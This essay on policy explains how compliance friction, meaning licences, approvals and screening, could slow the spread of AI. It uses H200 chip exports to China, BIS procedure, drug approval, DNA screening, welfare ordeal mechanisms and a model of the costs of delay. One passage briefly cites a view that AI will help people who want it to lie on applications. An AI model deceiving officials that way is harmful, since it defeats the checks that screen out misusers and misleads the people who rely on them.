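# Using compliance friction to slow the spread of AI

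## What compliance friction is and how it slows a technology

Compliance friction is the time, cost, effort and uncertainty that a rule adds to an activity it still permits. Export licences, drug approvals, customer checks and inspections all produce it. Most writing on the subject treats friction as waste. *Unsnarling the Red Tape* (Chaudhri, Korth and colleagues, 2026), for instance, proposes software to reduce it. In AI policy, some have suggested keeping or adding friction on purpose so that advanced AI reaches new users and countries more slowly. This would affect both diffusion, the ordinary adoption of a technology across users and countries, and proliferation, the spread of a capability to more actors, including some who may misuse it. The same paperwork usually slows both, because officials reviewing an application do not yet know whether the applicant is likely to misuse the technology.

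### An AI chip order waiting for a licence

Nvidia, the American company that designs many of the chips used for advanced AI, needs a licence to sell its H200 chip to a Chinese buyer such as Alibaba. The licence comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that controls dual-use exports (goods, software or knowledge with both civilian and military or harmful uses). On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that approved customers in China could buy the H200, and BIS changed its rules to allow this on 15 January 2026. In early February the sales were still waiting on a national security review, and Chinese customers were holding back orders until they knew whether BIS would grant licences and on what conditions, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chip Sales to China Held Up by US State Department* (2026), which cited a Financial Times report.

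BIS tables dated 11 May 2026 list 75,000 Nvidia chips for Alibaba as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Caixin's *美国接受中企340万颗芯片出口申请 仅批87.9万大量未出货* (2026) counts 948,950 chips in applications naming Alibaba and its subsidiaries. Across all Chinese buyers, companies applied to sell 3.4 million chips and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Five months after the president agreed to the sales, Alibaba had a licence for part of what it wanted, and US records showed no chips shipped under it.

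A ban, unlike friction, cannot be overcome with patience or paperwork. In April 2025 the US government stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had tailored to the Chinese market, and did not reverse the policy until July (RTHK, *Nvidia 'starting to get chip export licences to China'*, 2025). A presumption of denial falls between a ban and friction. Exporters may apply, but they expect a no because BIS refuses applications unless the applicant shows strong reason otherwise. The H200 fell under that policy for China until January 2026, when it moved to case-by-case review, in which BIS judges each application on its facts with no default answer.

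A tax raises the price of goods, but a buyer who pays it can have them at once, and the government keeps the money. A month of waiting burdens the applicant without raising any revenue. The H200 policy combines a licence with a tax. According to Tom's Hardware, the chips travel from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to the United States for inspection, where the government collects a 25% duty before they go on to China. For the H20, the arrangement was a 15% share of revenue, as Oelofse (2025) reported in *Nvidia, AMD to pay US 15% of AI chip sales to China*. Later that month, however, Nvidia's finance chief told investors that the government had published no regulation requiring it (Fortune, 2025). The licence itself has to be free because the Constitution prohibits federal export taxes and a statute bars BIS from charging fees to consider or issue a licence, according to the Congressional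 Research Service. Any burden the licensing process puts on an exporter therefore consists of time, effort and uncertainty.

A safety standard sets requirements for a product, and anyone whose product meets them may sell it. The H200 rule contains something close to a safety standard, though an unusual one because it caps performance. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a chip qualifies for case-by-case review only if its processing performance and memory bandwidth are below set ceilings, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment to confirm the specifications. But even if a chip passes the test, its exporter can still wait months for a discretionary licensing decision.

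### Four ways friction acts

A simple inequality covers most of what friction does to an applicant. Let V be the profit from the activity if it could start today, d the share of that profit lost with each month of delay, T the wait in months, p the chance of approval, and C the cost of applying and complying, most of which the applicant pays whatever the answer. A firm that cares only about expected profit applies when

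p × V × (1 − d)^T > C

Suppose approval takes six months, the deal loses 3% of its value each month, the chance of approval is 50%, and compliance costs $100,000. An exporter with $10 million at stake would apply, because it expects about $4.2 million before compliance costs. An exporter with $200,000 at stake would expect only about $83,000, which is less than the cost of compliance, so it would not apply. If approval were certain, that exporter would expect about $167,000 and would apply despite the wait.

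Waiting time enters through T and d. It does the most harm when a product loses value quickly, as a chip does when a faster model will soon replace it. Chaudhri and colleagues add that capital and labour may stand idle while approvals are pending. The best recent evidence of exporters' experience is *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It received 31 substantive responses in early 2026. More than half reported average reviews of over 180 days, and 42% of respondents had paid to hold inventory while they waited. The survey went out through three industry associations whose members want faster licensing, so firms with bad experiences may be over-represented.

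The fixed cost of compliance, C, is easy to underestimate from the official figures. BIS estimates that its application form takes 29.7 minutes. But to get an H200 application reviewed case by case, the exporter must also certify that American customers will face no delay, document how the buyer screens its own users, list certain remote users of the chips and arrange the laboratory test. In the CSIS survey, 94% of respondents had full-time export compliance staff and 40% had hired outside consultants or lawyers to help obtain licences. A large company spreads such costs over many sales. Chaudhri and colleagues observe that small firms and new entrants find them disproportionately hard to absorb, and count the work of finding out which rules apply as part of the burden. The CSIS survey provides little evidence about small firms, since nearly all of its respondents had more than 500 employees.

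Uncertainty about the answer lowers p and also makes planning harder, an effect the inequality leaves out. A firm can plan around a wait of exactly six months, but neither it nor its customer can easily plan around one that might last one month or twelve, with unknown conditions at the end. This is why the Chinese buyers placed no orders in February 2026. Several CSIS respondents had stopped pursuing some opportunities because the timelines had become too unpredictable.

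Compliance friction also deters some people from applying at all. This effect is the hardest to measure because an application that nobody files leaves no record. When BIS dropped the presumption of denial for the H200 class, it expected 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default. That figure is a forecast for a paperwork budget, not a count, but it amounts to an official acknowledgement that the old policy had kept applicants away. Deterrence can also change products. A fifth of the firms in the CSIS survey were restructuring their business to avoid items in certain control categories.

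### Intended, tolerated and accidental delay

The same wait can have different origins. Friction is intended when someone with authority wants the time to pass or wants the burden to sort applicants. Economists call a burden that sorts applicants an ordeal mechanism, because only those who value the thing enough will bear it. US law, for example, intentionally delays licences for certain militarily significant exports to Iran, North Korea or Syria. The government must notify Congress 30 days before BIS issues the licence, and this requirement is the only reason for the wait.

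Officials tolerate friction when the delay is a by-product of a check they want for its own sake. An office that wants to know whether a foreign buyer exists, for example, accepts that confirming it takes weeks. Incentives also help slow procedures survive. Chaudhri and colleagues argue that agencies suffer more for permitting something that later causes harm than for delaying something useful.

Some friction also comes from understaffed licensing offices. The US export bureau had pushed out experts and lost staff through buyouts and resignations, and in August 2025 thousands of licence applications were stalled, according to two sources cited in Maritime Professional's *US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals* (2025).

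Accidental and intended delays are hard to tell apart from outside. Respondents to the CSIS survey described China-bound applications waiting at the last stage until BIS leaders issued policy guidance, which sounds deliberate, while CSIS judged the problems to be mainly administrative. Both may be right about different applications. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* adds that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people with knowledge of the matter. If a wait shrinks when the head of the office asks, at least part of it was a choice. Staffing offers a rough test, since doubling the office's staff would remove most accidental delay but not intended delay.

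### The US export licence, step by step

Under *Part 750* of the export regulations, which governs applications, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counts processing time in calendar days from registration, when an application enters its electronic system. BIS staff return applications they cannot register. They also return a registered application without action if they find a crucial defect that they cannot get corrected. A resubmitted application starts again from day zero.

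In the first nine days BIS checks the item's classification and asks for anything missing. It then approves the application, announces that it intends to deny it, returns it because no licence is necessary, or refers it to other agencies, chiefly the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. Those agencies have 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. An agency that recommends denial must give reasons and cite the statute and regulation behind them. An agency that sends no reasoned recommendation in time is treated as having no objection. If the agencies disagree, the dispute goes up through a series of committees.

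| Step | Who acts | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review | BIS | 9 | 9 |
| Recommendations | Defense, State, Energy and others | 30 | 39 |
| Decision on a dispute | Chair of the Operating Committee | 14 | 53 |
| Time to appeal | Any agency that disagrees | 5 | 58 |
| Majority vote | Advisory Committee on Export Policy | 11 | 69 |
| Time to appeal | Any dissenting agency | 5 | 74 |
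| Majority vote | Export Administration Review Board | 11 | 85 |
| Time to appeal to the President | Any dissenting agency | 5 | 90 |

BIS must resolve every application or refer it to the President within 90 days, which is the total if every step in the table takes the maximum time allowed. An application that no agency disputes should need no more than about 39 days.

The 90 days leave out a good deal, however. Part 750 lists eight situations in which the clock stops:

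- the applicant agrees to a delay, for example while answering questions or negotiating conditions
- officials carry out a pre-licence check on the buyer (an end-use check made before shipment)
- the US government seeks assurances from a foreign government about how the buyer will use the item
- a treaty or arrangement requires consultation with another government
- a multilateral export control regime has to review the case
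- Congress must receive the 30-day notice for countries that the US designates as supporters of terrorism
- Congress must receive notice of certain other exports
- the item is a satellite for launch, which needs separate security plans and monitoring

Several of these have no time limit. Officials have five days to request a pre-licence check once they find it necessary and five days to report the analysis, but the check itself has no deadline. If the buyer or its government prevents the check, BIS weighs that in its decision. The exporter also doesn't receive a licence by default when day 90 passes, although an agency that doesn't respond to another agency is treated as having consented.

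If BIS intends to deny an application, it must notify the applicant within five days of the decision. The notice must give the reasons, as far as national security allows, and any changes that would make BIS reconsider. The applicant has 20 days to respond. The denial becomes final on the 45th day unless BIS reconsiders, and the applicant then has another 45 days to appeal. An approval covers only the item, use and parties named in the application, and BIS can revoke it without notice.

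### A drug approval and a DNA order

Before testing a new medicine on people in the United States, a company sends its laboratory and animal data to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and waits 30 days, during which the agency can block the trials. The trials usually run in three phases, from small ones that test safety to large ones that test whether the drug works, and they commonly take years. The company then submits the results, normally with a fee of more than $4 million. FDA staff take up to 60 days to decide whether the application is complete. For a new active ingredient, they aim to finish a standard review within ten months after that, or a priority review within six. They either approve the drug or send a letter listing the deficiencies, which can lead to another round of review. The company may not market the drug before approval. To sell it abroad, the company must apply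 again in each country or region, which contributes to launch lag, the time between a drug's first sale anywhere and its first sale in a given country.

Researchers order synthetic DNA from private companies by uploading the genetic sequence they want. Before making it, a provider that screens orders checks the buyer's identity and legitimate need, and uses software to compare the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Most orders match nothing of concern and go straight to production. When one does match, the provider's specialists examine it and may ask what the work is for, who will supervise it and whether the laboratory has the right permits. They then fill the order or refuse it, and may report it to the authorities. In the United States, screening began as a voluntary industry practice and has since become the subject of executive and legislative action. *Nucleic acid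 synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) traces this history alongside similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand.

Compliance delays differ in their cause and in who bears them. Exporters mostly wait for officials to decide. Every drug applicant has to produce evidence, which takes far longer than waiting for it to be reviewed. Ordinary customers ordering DNA may hardly notice the check, and nearly all of the delay falls on the few whose orders are flagged.

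### Chips, model weights and hosted access

Rules can target three things in AI, of which chips are the most like other controlled goods. Chips are physical, officials can count them, and they are shipped across borders, so a government can require a licence, hold a shipment for testing, limit quantities and send inspectors afterwards. The H200 rule uses most of these measures, including a cap on each product's total shipments to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to customers in the United States. All four kinds of friction can apply to chips. The weak point is diversion, in which a lawfully sold item is passed to a buyer or country that was not allowed to have it.

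Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and together with the code that runs them they make up the model. They are stored as a file, which is very easy to copy. While a developer keeps the weights on its own machines, a rule can slow their release or transfer by requiring a review, a licence or better security first. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Once the weights are published, there is no sale or shipment left to check, so nearly all the friction has to come before release.

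With hosted access, the model's weights stay on the provider's computers and users send requests to it there. The provider can verify identities, keep a waiting list, open sensitive functions only to vetted users and close an account at any time. This friction can be light, continuous and reversible, as with a DNA order. Chips can also be rented remotely, which lets a customer train a model on hardware that never crosses a border. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore requires the buyer of H200s to screen its remote users, and the exporter to list those located in, or with a parent company in, eight places including China, Russia and Iran.

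### Four questions for comparing regimes

The delay a rule causes should be measured against what would have happened without the rule. A legal deadline is a poor substitute for that comparison when the countdown can be paused. For the H200, one would also have to subtract the time buyers spent waiting for permission from Beijing.

An average delay can hide differences in who a rule affects and how much. The same rule might delay a large company by two weeks and drive a small one out of the market, or hold up honest applicants but not smugglers, who file nothing.

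Buyers may respond to a control by turning to a supplier it does not cover. The existence of a comparable product from such a supplier is called foreign availability. In the CSIS survey, 88% of respondents said that international competitors made comparable products, though only 43% said those competitors faced no comparable controls.

To show that a delay was useful, one has to name something people did with the extra time, such as fixing vulnerable software or preparing a medical countermeasure, and show that it would have come too late without the delay.

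## The case for friction: delay gives defenders time

Supporters of deliberate friction argue that delaying a dangerous capability by some months may let defenders prepare before attackers can use it, even if the capability will eventually reach almost everyone.

### Adaptation buffers

Much of the vocabulary for this argument comes from *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, by the AI policy researcher Helen Toner. People who worry about AI safety often reason that AI is improving at coding and science, so it may soon make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen. They add that some people would try, and that society cannot yet reliably stop them. Toner accepts these premises but rejects the conclusion that governments must prevent widespread access to models with these capabilities indefinitely.

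Toner's objection rests on two opposing cost trends. Training the world's best model keeps getting more expensive, but once a developer has reached a given level of performance, the cost of matching it falls quickly. She therefore distinguishes policies that target the frontier, meaning the most advanced systems at the time, from policies that target a fixed capability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox in a garage. Few organisations can afford the computing clusters that frontier systems need, so a government can keep track of them. But the number of people who can reach a fixed capability keeps growing, often until anyone with a gaming computer can do it.

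Toner illustrates the problem with an imaginary history of nuclear technology in which the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb keeps shrinking. At first inspectors could watch the large stockpiles and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective, and she expects the same of a permanent effort to contain misusable AI.

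Toner proposes making the most of the adaptation buffer instead, the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability, when defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. For cybersecurity, she suggests helping infrastructure operators rework their defences, building the newest models' skills into widely used security software, and planning for recovery from major attacks. For biology, she suggests screening DNA orders, developing broad-spectrum antivirals, stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring. Many of these measures involve no AI. Toner says she is not an expert in either field and offers them only as a sketch.

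The buffer grows if better forecasts and tests of dangerous capabilities let defenders start earlier, or if friction slows release and gives them longer to finish. When Toner wrote, developers were keeping their most advanced models private, and comparable open-weight models followed months or years later. She calls this lag "precautionary friction" and supports it, along with limited and targeted efforts to stop a capability from spreading.

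Toner does not promise that this will work. Several new threats could arrive within a few years, or someone could find a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Overhauling the security of critical infrastructure could also prove too hard. She excludes the risk of AI systems escaping human control from the argument, because people have long experience with the misuse of new tools but no experience with machines more capable than themselves. She is also more favourable to chip export controls aimed at the frontier. They cannot stop someone from running eight processors in a basement, but they might reduce the number of organisations able to assemble hundreds of thousands. The H200 licences are therefore easier to justify as a way to slow China's largest AI developers than to keep a particular capability from terrorists.

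In 2026 AI companies began applying the idea to cybersecurity. In April, Anthropic gave a small group of organisations access to Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so that they could repair their own software first. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Alex Stamos, the chief product officer of the security firm Corridor, called this programme, Project Glasswing, "really necessary" and thought open-weight models might catch up in about six months. Barry measured a similar gap for the research organisation Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. By October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* was describing a "defender's window", a limited opportunity to strengthen protections before advanced hacking capabilities become widely available. OpenAI sells the models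 it wants defenders to use, so it has a commercial interest in this account.

*Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) connects the programme to adaptation buffers and lists the drawbacks of such buffers. Useful products reach the public later. Outsiders cannot easily check a developer's claims about a model that few people may use, and organisations without access fall behind those that have it. The paper compares a delay that nobody uses to China's experience with Covid-19. China largely kept the virus out for two years, but its vaccines were weaker than the Western mRNA ones and too few elderly people took them. When the restrictions ended, a wave of deaths followed.

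### Nonproliferation and adaptation

Toner was answering *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They argue that rival states can deter one another with threats of sabotage, but that terrorists are too unpredictable to deter reliably. In their view, governments must therefore limit what terrorists can do, as they already do with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

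Hendrycks and colleagues would treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Anyone selling high-end AI chips would apply for a licence listing the chips, the recipient and any intended transfers. Sellers with a good compliance record could earn an exemption if they reported every resale or relocation. More enforcement officers would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, aided by tamper-evident cameras, and smugglers would face fines, prosecution or a ban on future shipments. Chips could also detect their location and shut down in the wrong country. The plan is meant to track chips "without stalling legitimate commerce", so the licence exists to create a record, and any delay is a side effect.

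They are stricter about model weights, because nobody can recall a file once it is public. They suggest an international agreement against releasing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist. That would be a ban, with no approval process that a patient applicant could complete. For hosted models, they prefer customer screening. A virologist with a legitimate need could use sensitive functions after verification, while a new anonymous account would stay restricted. The provider could cut off anyone who misused the model, and they would have to get past the identity check again to return.

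Hendrycks and colleagues are wary of government licences for AI models because, they argue, best practice in AI safeguards can change every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. They suggest that developers be presumed partly responsible when someone uses their systems to cause major harm. So even this strong version of nonproliferation puts most of its compliance friction on chip sales and on customers who want dangerous capabilities.

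The two camps may disagree less than they seem to. Toner finds that many people who call for nonproliferation, when pressed, want to delay open releases by a year or two to give defenders time to adapt. She reads Hendrycks and colleagues, however, as wanting restrictions with no end date. Such restrictions would have to keep working as the capability gets cheaper, not just until defences are ready.

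*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes capability-modifying interventions, which change what AI systems exist or who can use them, from adaptation, which reduces the harm from a given level of spread. Climate policy has a similar division between cutting emissions and preparing for a warmer world. Compliance friction is a capability-modifying intervention, and adaptation is what defenders can do in the time it gives them. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues expect capability-modifying interventions to become less practical as more people can afford to train capable models, and they point out that these interventions restrict beneficial uses along with harmful ones.

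Adaptation can work at three points. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or more costly, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. Against a terrorist cyberattack on a power grid, avoidance might mean international agreements that help police trace and prosecute the attackers. Defence might mean using AI to find and patch weaknesses in the grid's software. Remedies would include backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid.

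To adapt, a society has to assess the risks, choose responses, carry them out and measure whether they worked, then repeat the cycle as AI changes. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release, in which a company gradually widens access to a model, because it gives society more time for this work. It also lets the company watch how a limited group uses the model before everyone has it. They acknowledge that adaptation can be very slow, noting that society took decades to act on smoking after people widely understood the harm. A six-month delay will be much more useful for patching software than for changing public habits.

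### Levels of friction

The time argument leaves open how heavy the burden should be and which activities should carry it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Levels of Friction*, places activities on a scale that runs from effortless to impossible:

- Level 0: automatic, subsidised or the default
- Level 1: legal, widely advertised and easy
- Level 2: available, but annoying to get
- Level 3: illegal or tricky, with some risk of trouble
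- Level 4: illegal, with serious efforts to stop or punish the person
- Level 5: something the world will mobilise to prevent, such as terrorism
- Level 6: physically impossible

An export licence with case-by-case review is a level 2 burden. Zvi thinks friction is bad by default, and he would move housing construction and drug development down to level 1. But he also thinks some systems depend on friction. Applying for a job used to take enough effort that an employer could post an opening and read the replies. AI has removed much of that effort in the software industry, and he says applying through a public portal there no longer works.

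Zvi's main example of useful friction is American sports gambling, which moved from level 2 to level 1 when phone apps and advertising made it easy. Participation then rose sharply. Rather than ban it, he would let people gamble at physical locations and leave determined users to find ways around the rules, since most of the harm comes from how easy and visible gambling has become. The same reasoning would support an AI rule that many people could evade with effort, provided most did not bother.

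Zvi also tells policymakers to consider relative friction as well as the absolute amount. Suppose a lawful chip purchase takes six months and a smuggled one takes two weeks. Smuggling may be difficult and risky, but the licensing requirement has still made it more attractive. He warns against burdening orderly, visible activities in ways that make disorderly alternatives comparatively easier. A rule that slowed access to closely monitored hosted models but left equally capable open-weight models untouched would do this.

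Zvi wants ordinary AI use that poses no catastrophic risk to stay at level 1. He puts developing frontier models "that might kill everyone" at level 2, with an option to move quickly to level 3 or 4, and wants someone to gather the information needed for that decision in advance. On this view, light friction now is partly preparation for heavier restrictions later. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public, and *Claude Mythos #2* describes the limited release as an attempt to give defenders the advantage they needed.

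Where friction is necessary, he would use a tax or attach the burden to some useful function, because waiting, unlike a fee, benefits nobody. By that standard, a month's delay is easier to defend if officials spend it inspecting the buyer's data centre than if the application sits unread.

### Who puts up with a burden

Friction does more good if it holds back the people most likely to cause harm. Economists have studied a similar sorting problem in welfare programmes, where governments want to reach people in need but cannot observe everyone's circumstances.

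The theory of ordeal mechanisms comes largely from *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1982). Suppose one person would gain 100 units of wellbeing from a benefit and another would gain only 10. If applying reduces each person's wellbeing by 11 units, the needier person applies, for a net gain of 89 units, and the other, who would lose 1 unit overall, does not. The government has directed the benefit to the needier person without knowing who that is, but it has wasted 11 units of that person's wellbeing to do so.

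The benefits can sometimes outweigh that waste. In another of their examples, limiting how much a recipient may earn makes the benefit less attractive to a better-paid impostor. The government can then raise the payment from 1.25 to 1.575 units of income without attracting the impostor, which leaves the recipient better off despite the limit. Similarly, an AI provider that verifies its customers can offer biologists functions that it would have to withhold if everyone were anonymous.

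Nichols and Zeckhauser write that for this to work, restrictions must impose "substantially greater costs on impostors than on intended recipients." They discuss a rule under which Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, paid for certain care only in hospital. Most very sick patients want to be in hospital anyway, so the rule burdens them much less than it burdens someone with a minor complaint. But it did burden a girl with viral encephalitis who preferred to be at home, until President Reagan had the requirement waived for her.

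A small burden can select the right people, as a randomised experiment in 400 Indonesian villages shows. *Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2014) studied a programme that pays very poor families about $130 a year for six years. In half the villages, government surveyors followed the usual procedure of visiting households on a list of likely candidates and enrolling those who passed a test based on about 30 household characteristics, such as the type of roof or ownership of a motorcycle. In the other half, families had to travel up to a few kilometres and queue to take the same test. Beneficiaries in the villages that required applications were poorer, consuming 21% less per person, and the very poorest households were twice as likely to receive the money as under the usual procedure.

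The journey did little to screen out better-off families. When the researchers moved some application sites further away, fewer people applied, but the extra distance deterred rich and poor alike. Their statistical model suggests that better-off families mostly stayed home because they expected to fail the test. In the earlier inequality, their chance of approval was so low that even a small cost outweighed the expected gain. The procedure was still far from perfect, since only about 60% of the very poor applied.

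American disability benefits provide a less encouraging case. Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, studied what happened when the Social Security Administration closed local offices that helped people apply. In the surrounding areas, applications fell by 10% and the number of people receiving benefits fell by 16%. They found 3.3 fewer applications and 2.6 fewer approvals per postal area each quarter. If the closures reduced approvals only by discouraging applications, officials would have approved nearly four-fifths of the people deterred. The effects were largest for people with moderately severe conditions and people with little education. Crowding at the remaining offices seems to have mattered more than the longer journey, which is a warning for any licensing system that creates friction by understaffing its offices.

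Officials checked eligibility in both countries, but the burdens fell on different people. In Indonesia, the people who stayed away tended to be those unlikely to qualify, while in the United States, many who qualified struggled with the application process. Under AI rules, small firms and independent researchers could struggle as the American applicants did, because they may have a good use for a model but nobody to handle the paperwork.

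Willingness to bear a burden can indicate need in a welfare programme, but for a dangerous capability it indicates only how much someone wants it. If the gain of 100 units goes to a criminal planning a large theft and the gain of 10 to a student curious about computer security, the same 11-unit burden deters the student but not the criminal. AI may make this worse, since it can fill in forms cheaply for anyone, and Zvi expects it to be especially helpful to people willing to have it lie for them.

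A defender of friction can reply that a burden should come with a check that attackers expect they would fail, as in Indonesia. A virologist at a university already has an employer, a laboratory and the right permits, so proving identity takes little effort. An impostor has to forge those things or recruit someone who has them. This argues for short procedures with good checks, and the worst combination would be a long queue before a weak check.

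Many potential misusers are also less determined than the criminal in the example. Zvi notes that fully stopping a determined thief or fraudster is usually too expensive, and that societies often settle for enough friction to deter most would-be offenders.

The time argument can hold even when the sorting fails. If an attacker waits six months for access, defenders still have six months to prepare. They lose that benefit only if the attacker gets the capability elsewhere in the meantime.

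### A simple model of delay

A short formula can show how much evasion a delay can tolerate. Let G be the number of months that defenders still need to prepare, and h the harm avoided in each of those months if no attacker has the capability. Let d be the length of the delay in months (in the earlier inequality it was the monthly loss of profit). Lawful users lose a benefit of b in each month of delay, and a share e of harmful access evades the delay altogether. Then

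Net value = (1 − e) × h × min(d, G) − b × d

The term min(d, G) means the smaller of d and G. Each month of delay avoids some harm until defenders are ready. After that, further delay avoids no harm, but lawful users continue to lose out.

This example uses purely illustrative values of G = 6 months, h = 2 and b = 0.3, in arbitrary units. If a three-month delay misses half of the harmful access, it avoids 3 units of harm and lawful users lose 0.9, for a net gain of 2.1. If it misses 90%, it avoids 0.6 units of harm, for a net loss of 0.3. The delay breaks even when e, the share of harmful access it misses, equals 1 − b/h, which is 0.85 here.

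| Length of delay | Net value if 50% evades | If 85% evades | If 90% evades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | +2.1 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 6 months | +4.2 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 12 months | +2.4 | −1.8 | −2.4 |
| 20 months | 0 | −4.2 | −4.8 |

Lawful users lose 0.3 for every month of delay after the sixth, with no further gain in return. With 50% evasion, a 20-month delay would cancel the entire benefit. The best delay is G if evasion is below the break-even rate and zero if it is above. If lawful users lose more each month than a perfect delay would save, no delay is worthwhile.

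The formula also helps show where people disagree about nonproliferation. If h were 20 instead of 2, a delay could miss up to 98.5% of harmful access and still break even, so someone who expects mass-casualty attacks can reasonably support controls that miss most harmful access. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, writes that AI's cyber risks began to materialise in October 2026 with a run of critical vulnerability disclosures, though we can't infer from this how much harm a delay would have avoided. Toner's objection to permanent controls concerns the other terms. As a capability becomes cheaper, more people can obtain it independently, which raises e, and enforcement has to reach more ordinary users, which raises b. A restriction that was worthwhile for six months can therefore become harmful if it stays in place.

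The largest omission is that many lawful users are defenders. The security researcher Joshua Saxe argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that defenders outnumber attackers, control the software under attack and can use the same models to find bugs before release. Restricting the models may therefore slow the repairs that the delay was supposed to allow. In the example with 50% evasion, the net gain of 2.1 disappears if the restriction delays defenders' preparation by just over one month. Giving defenders early access, as Glasswing does, addresses part of this problem. But Ee and Kraprayoon point out that hospitals, utilities and port authorities often lack the staff and money to turn access into better security.

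The formula also assumes that defenders work throughout the delay. If they start only once the capability is public, attackers who waited will find the same weaknesses. e also has to measure harm rather than the number of people. A rule that stops nine out of ten would-be hackers has a high e if the tenth does most of the damage.

Treating h as a steady monthly amount suits frequent cybercrime better than a rare pandemic, where almost all the expected harm may come from a single event. Nobody knows G in advance, so an official who sets a six-month delay has to guess whether defenders will need two months or twenty, and decide what evidence would justify ending the delay early or extending it.

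## The cases against: friction is bypassed, and quick rules work better

Critics of deliberate friction make two separate arguments. Some think it fails because the people it targets get around it while everyone else waits, so they would rather not have an AI licensing office at all. Others want strict controls on dangerous technology but see no merit in the delay itself, so they would hire more staff for the office to run the same checks faster.

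### Why licences might not stop anyone

OpenAI and others proposed requiring developers to have a licence to build the most powerful AI models. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that a malicious developer can train a model without a licence. To catch that developer, a government would have to monitor the data centres where training happens, which works only as long as training needs a data centre large enough to notice.

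However, training costs keep falling. Between 2012 and 2019, training an image classifier to a fixed standard became 44 times cheaper. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost about $2.3 million to match seven years later. Training Falcon, one of the best openly available language models in 2023, took 384 Nvidia chips and 60 days, which Narayanan and Kapoor priced at less than $1 million. They concluded that licensing could delay the spread of such models by a few years at most, because after that too many people could afford to train one for anyone to police them all.

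This argument is strongest against licences for training, because they rely on the people they restrain to cooperate. A rule on selling chips or DNA applies to the seller instead. Nvidia has a lot to lose by breaking such a rule, so a criminal has to deceive Nvidia or find another source.

Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about controls that work at first. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that keeping powerful models in a few hands creates single points of failure. Someone might leak a model's weights, or an adversary might learn to train an equivalent, and a society that had relied on the control would have few other defenses ready. Products built on the same model would also share its flaws, much as computers running Windows fell to the same worms in the 2000s. And only employees of a few companies would have enough access to the best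 models to do safety research on them.

Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm. Someone planning a biological attack still has to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and master skills that are hard to learn from text. Defenders can intervene at each of those steps. Like Toner, Narayanan and Kapoor would screen DNA orders. They would also track dangerous materials and ask trusted experts to look for gaps. In cybersecurity, they point to fuzzers, programs that find bugs by bombarding software with unusual inputs. Fuzzers have outperformed people at this for years and anyone can download them, yet they have mainly helped defenders, who have deeper access to their own systems. On the early internet, though, teenagers brought down major shopping sites, and Narayanan and Kapoor grant that government action might have reduced the damage.

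Relying on a single chokepoint is brittle. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a control stops 90% of attackers while it works but has a 30% chance of failing completely. On average, 37% of attackers get through. Three independent defences that each stop half of the attackers who reach them let through 12.5%, or 25% if one of the three fails completely. This is a reason to add other defences but not to drop the control, because using all four lets through less than 5% on average. The case against the control therefore has to rest on the burden it imposes or the effort it diverts from other defences. The defences may also be less independent than the example assumes, since an AI that helps with every step of an attack would weaken all of them at once.

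Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the question in May 2026, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute on whether AI risks require extraordinary government intervention. They count an intervention as more extraordinary if it acts on harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They think an intervention with more of these features needs a stronger justification.

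They accept that government testing before a model's release, if done well, could give defenders more time, and they call chip export controls a modest intervention on which reasonable people can disagree. But they now expect nonproliferation to delay the spread of AI by a few months, whereas in 2023 they thought it might delay it by a few years, because open-weight models and public access to hosted models follow the frontier so closely. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fits that estimate. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that independent measures put it within one generation of the American frontier and that Moonshot released its weights in July 2026.

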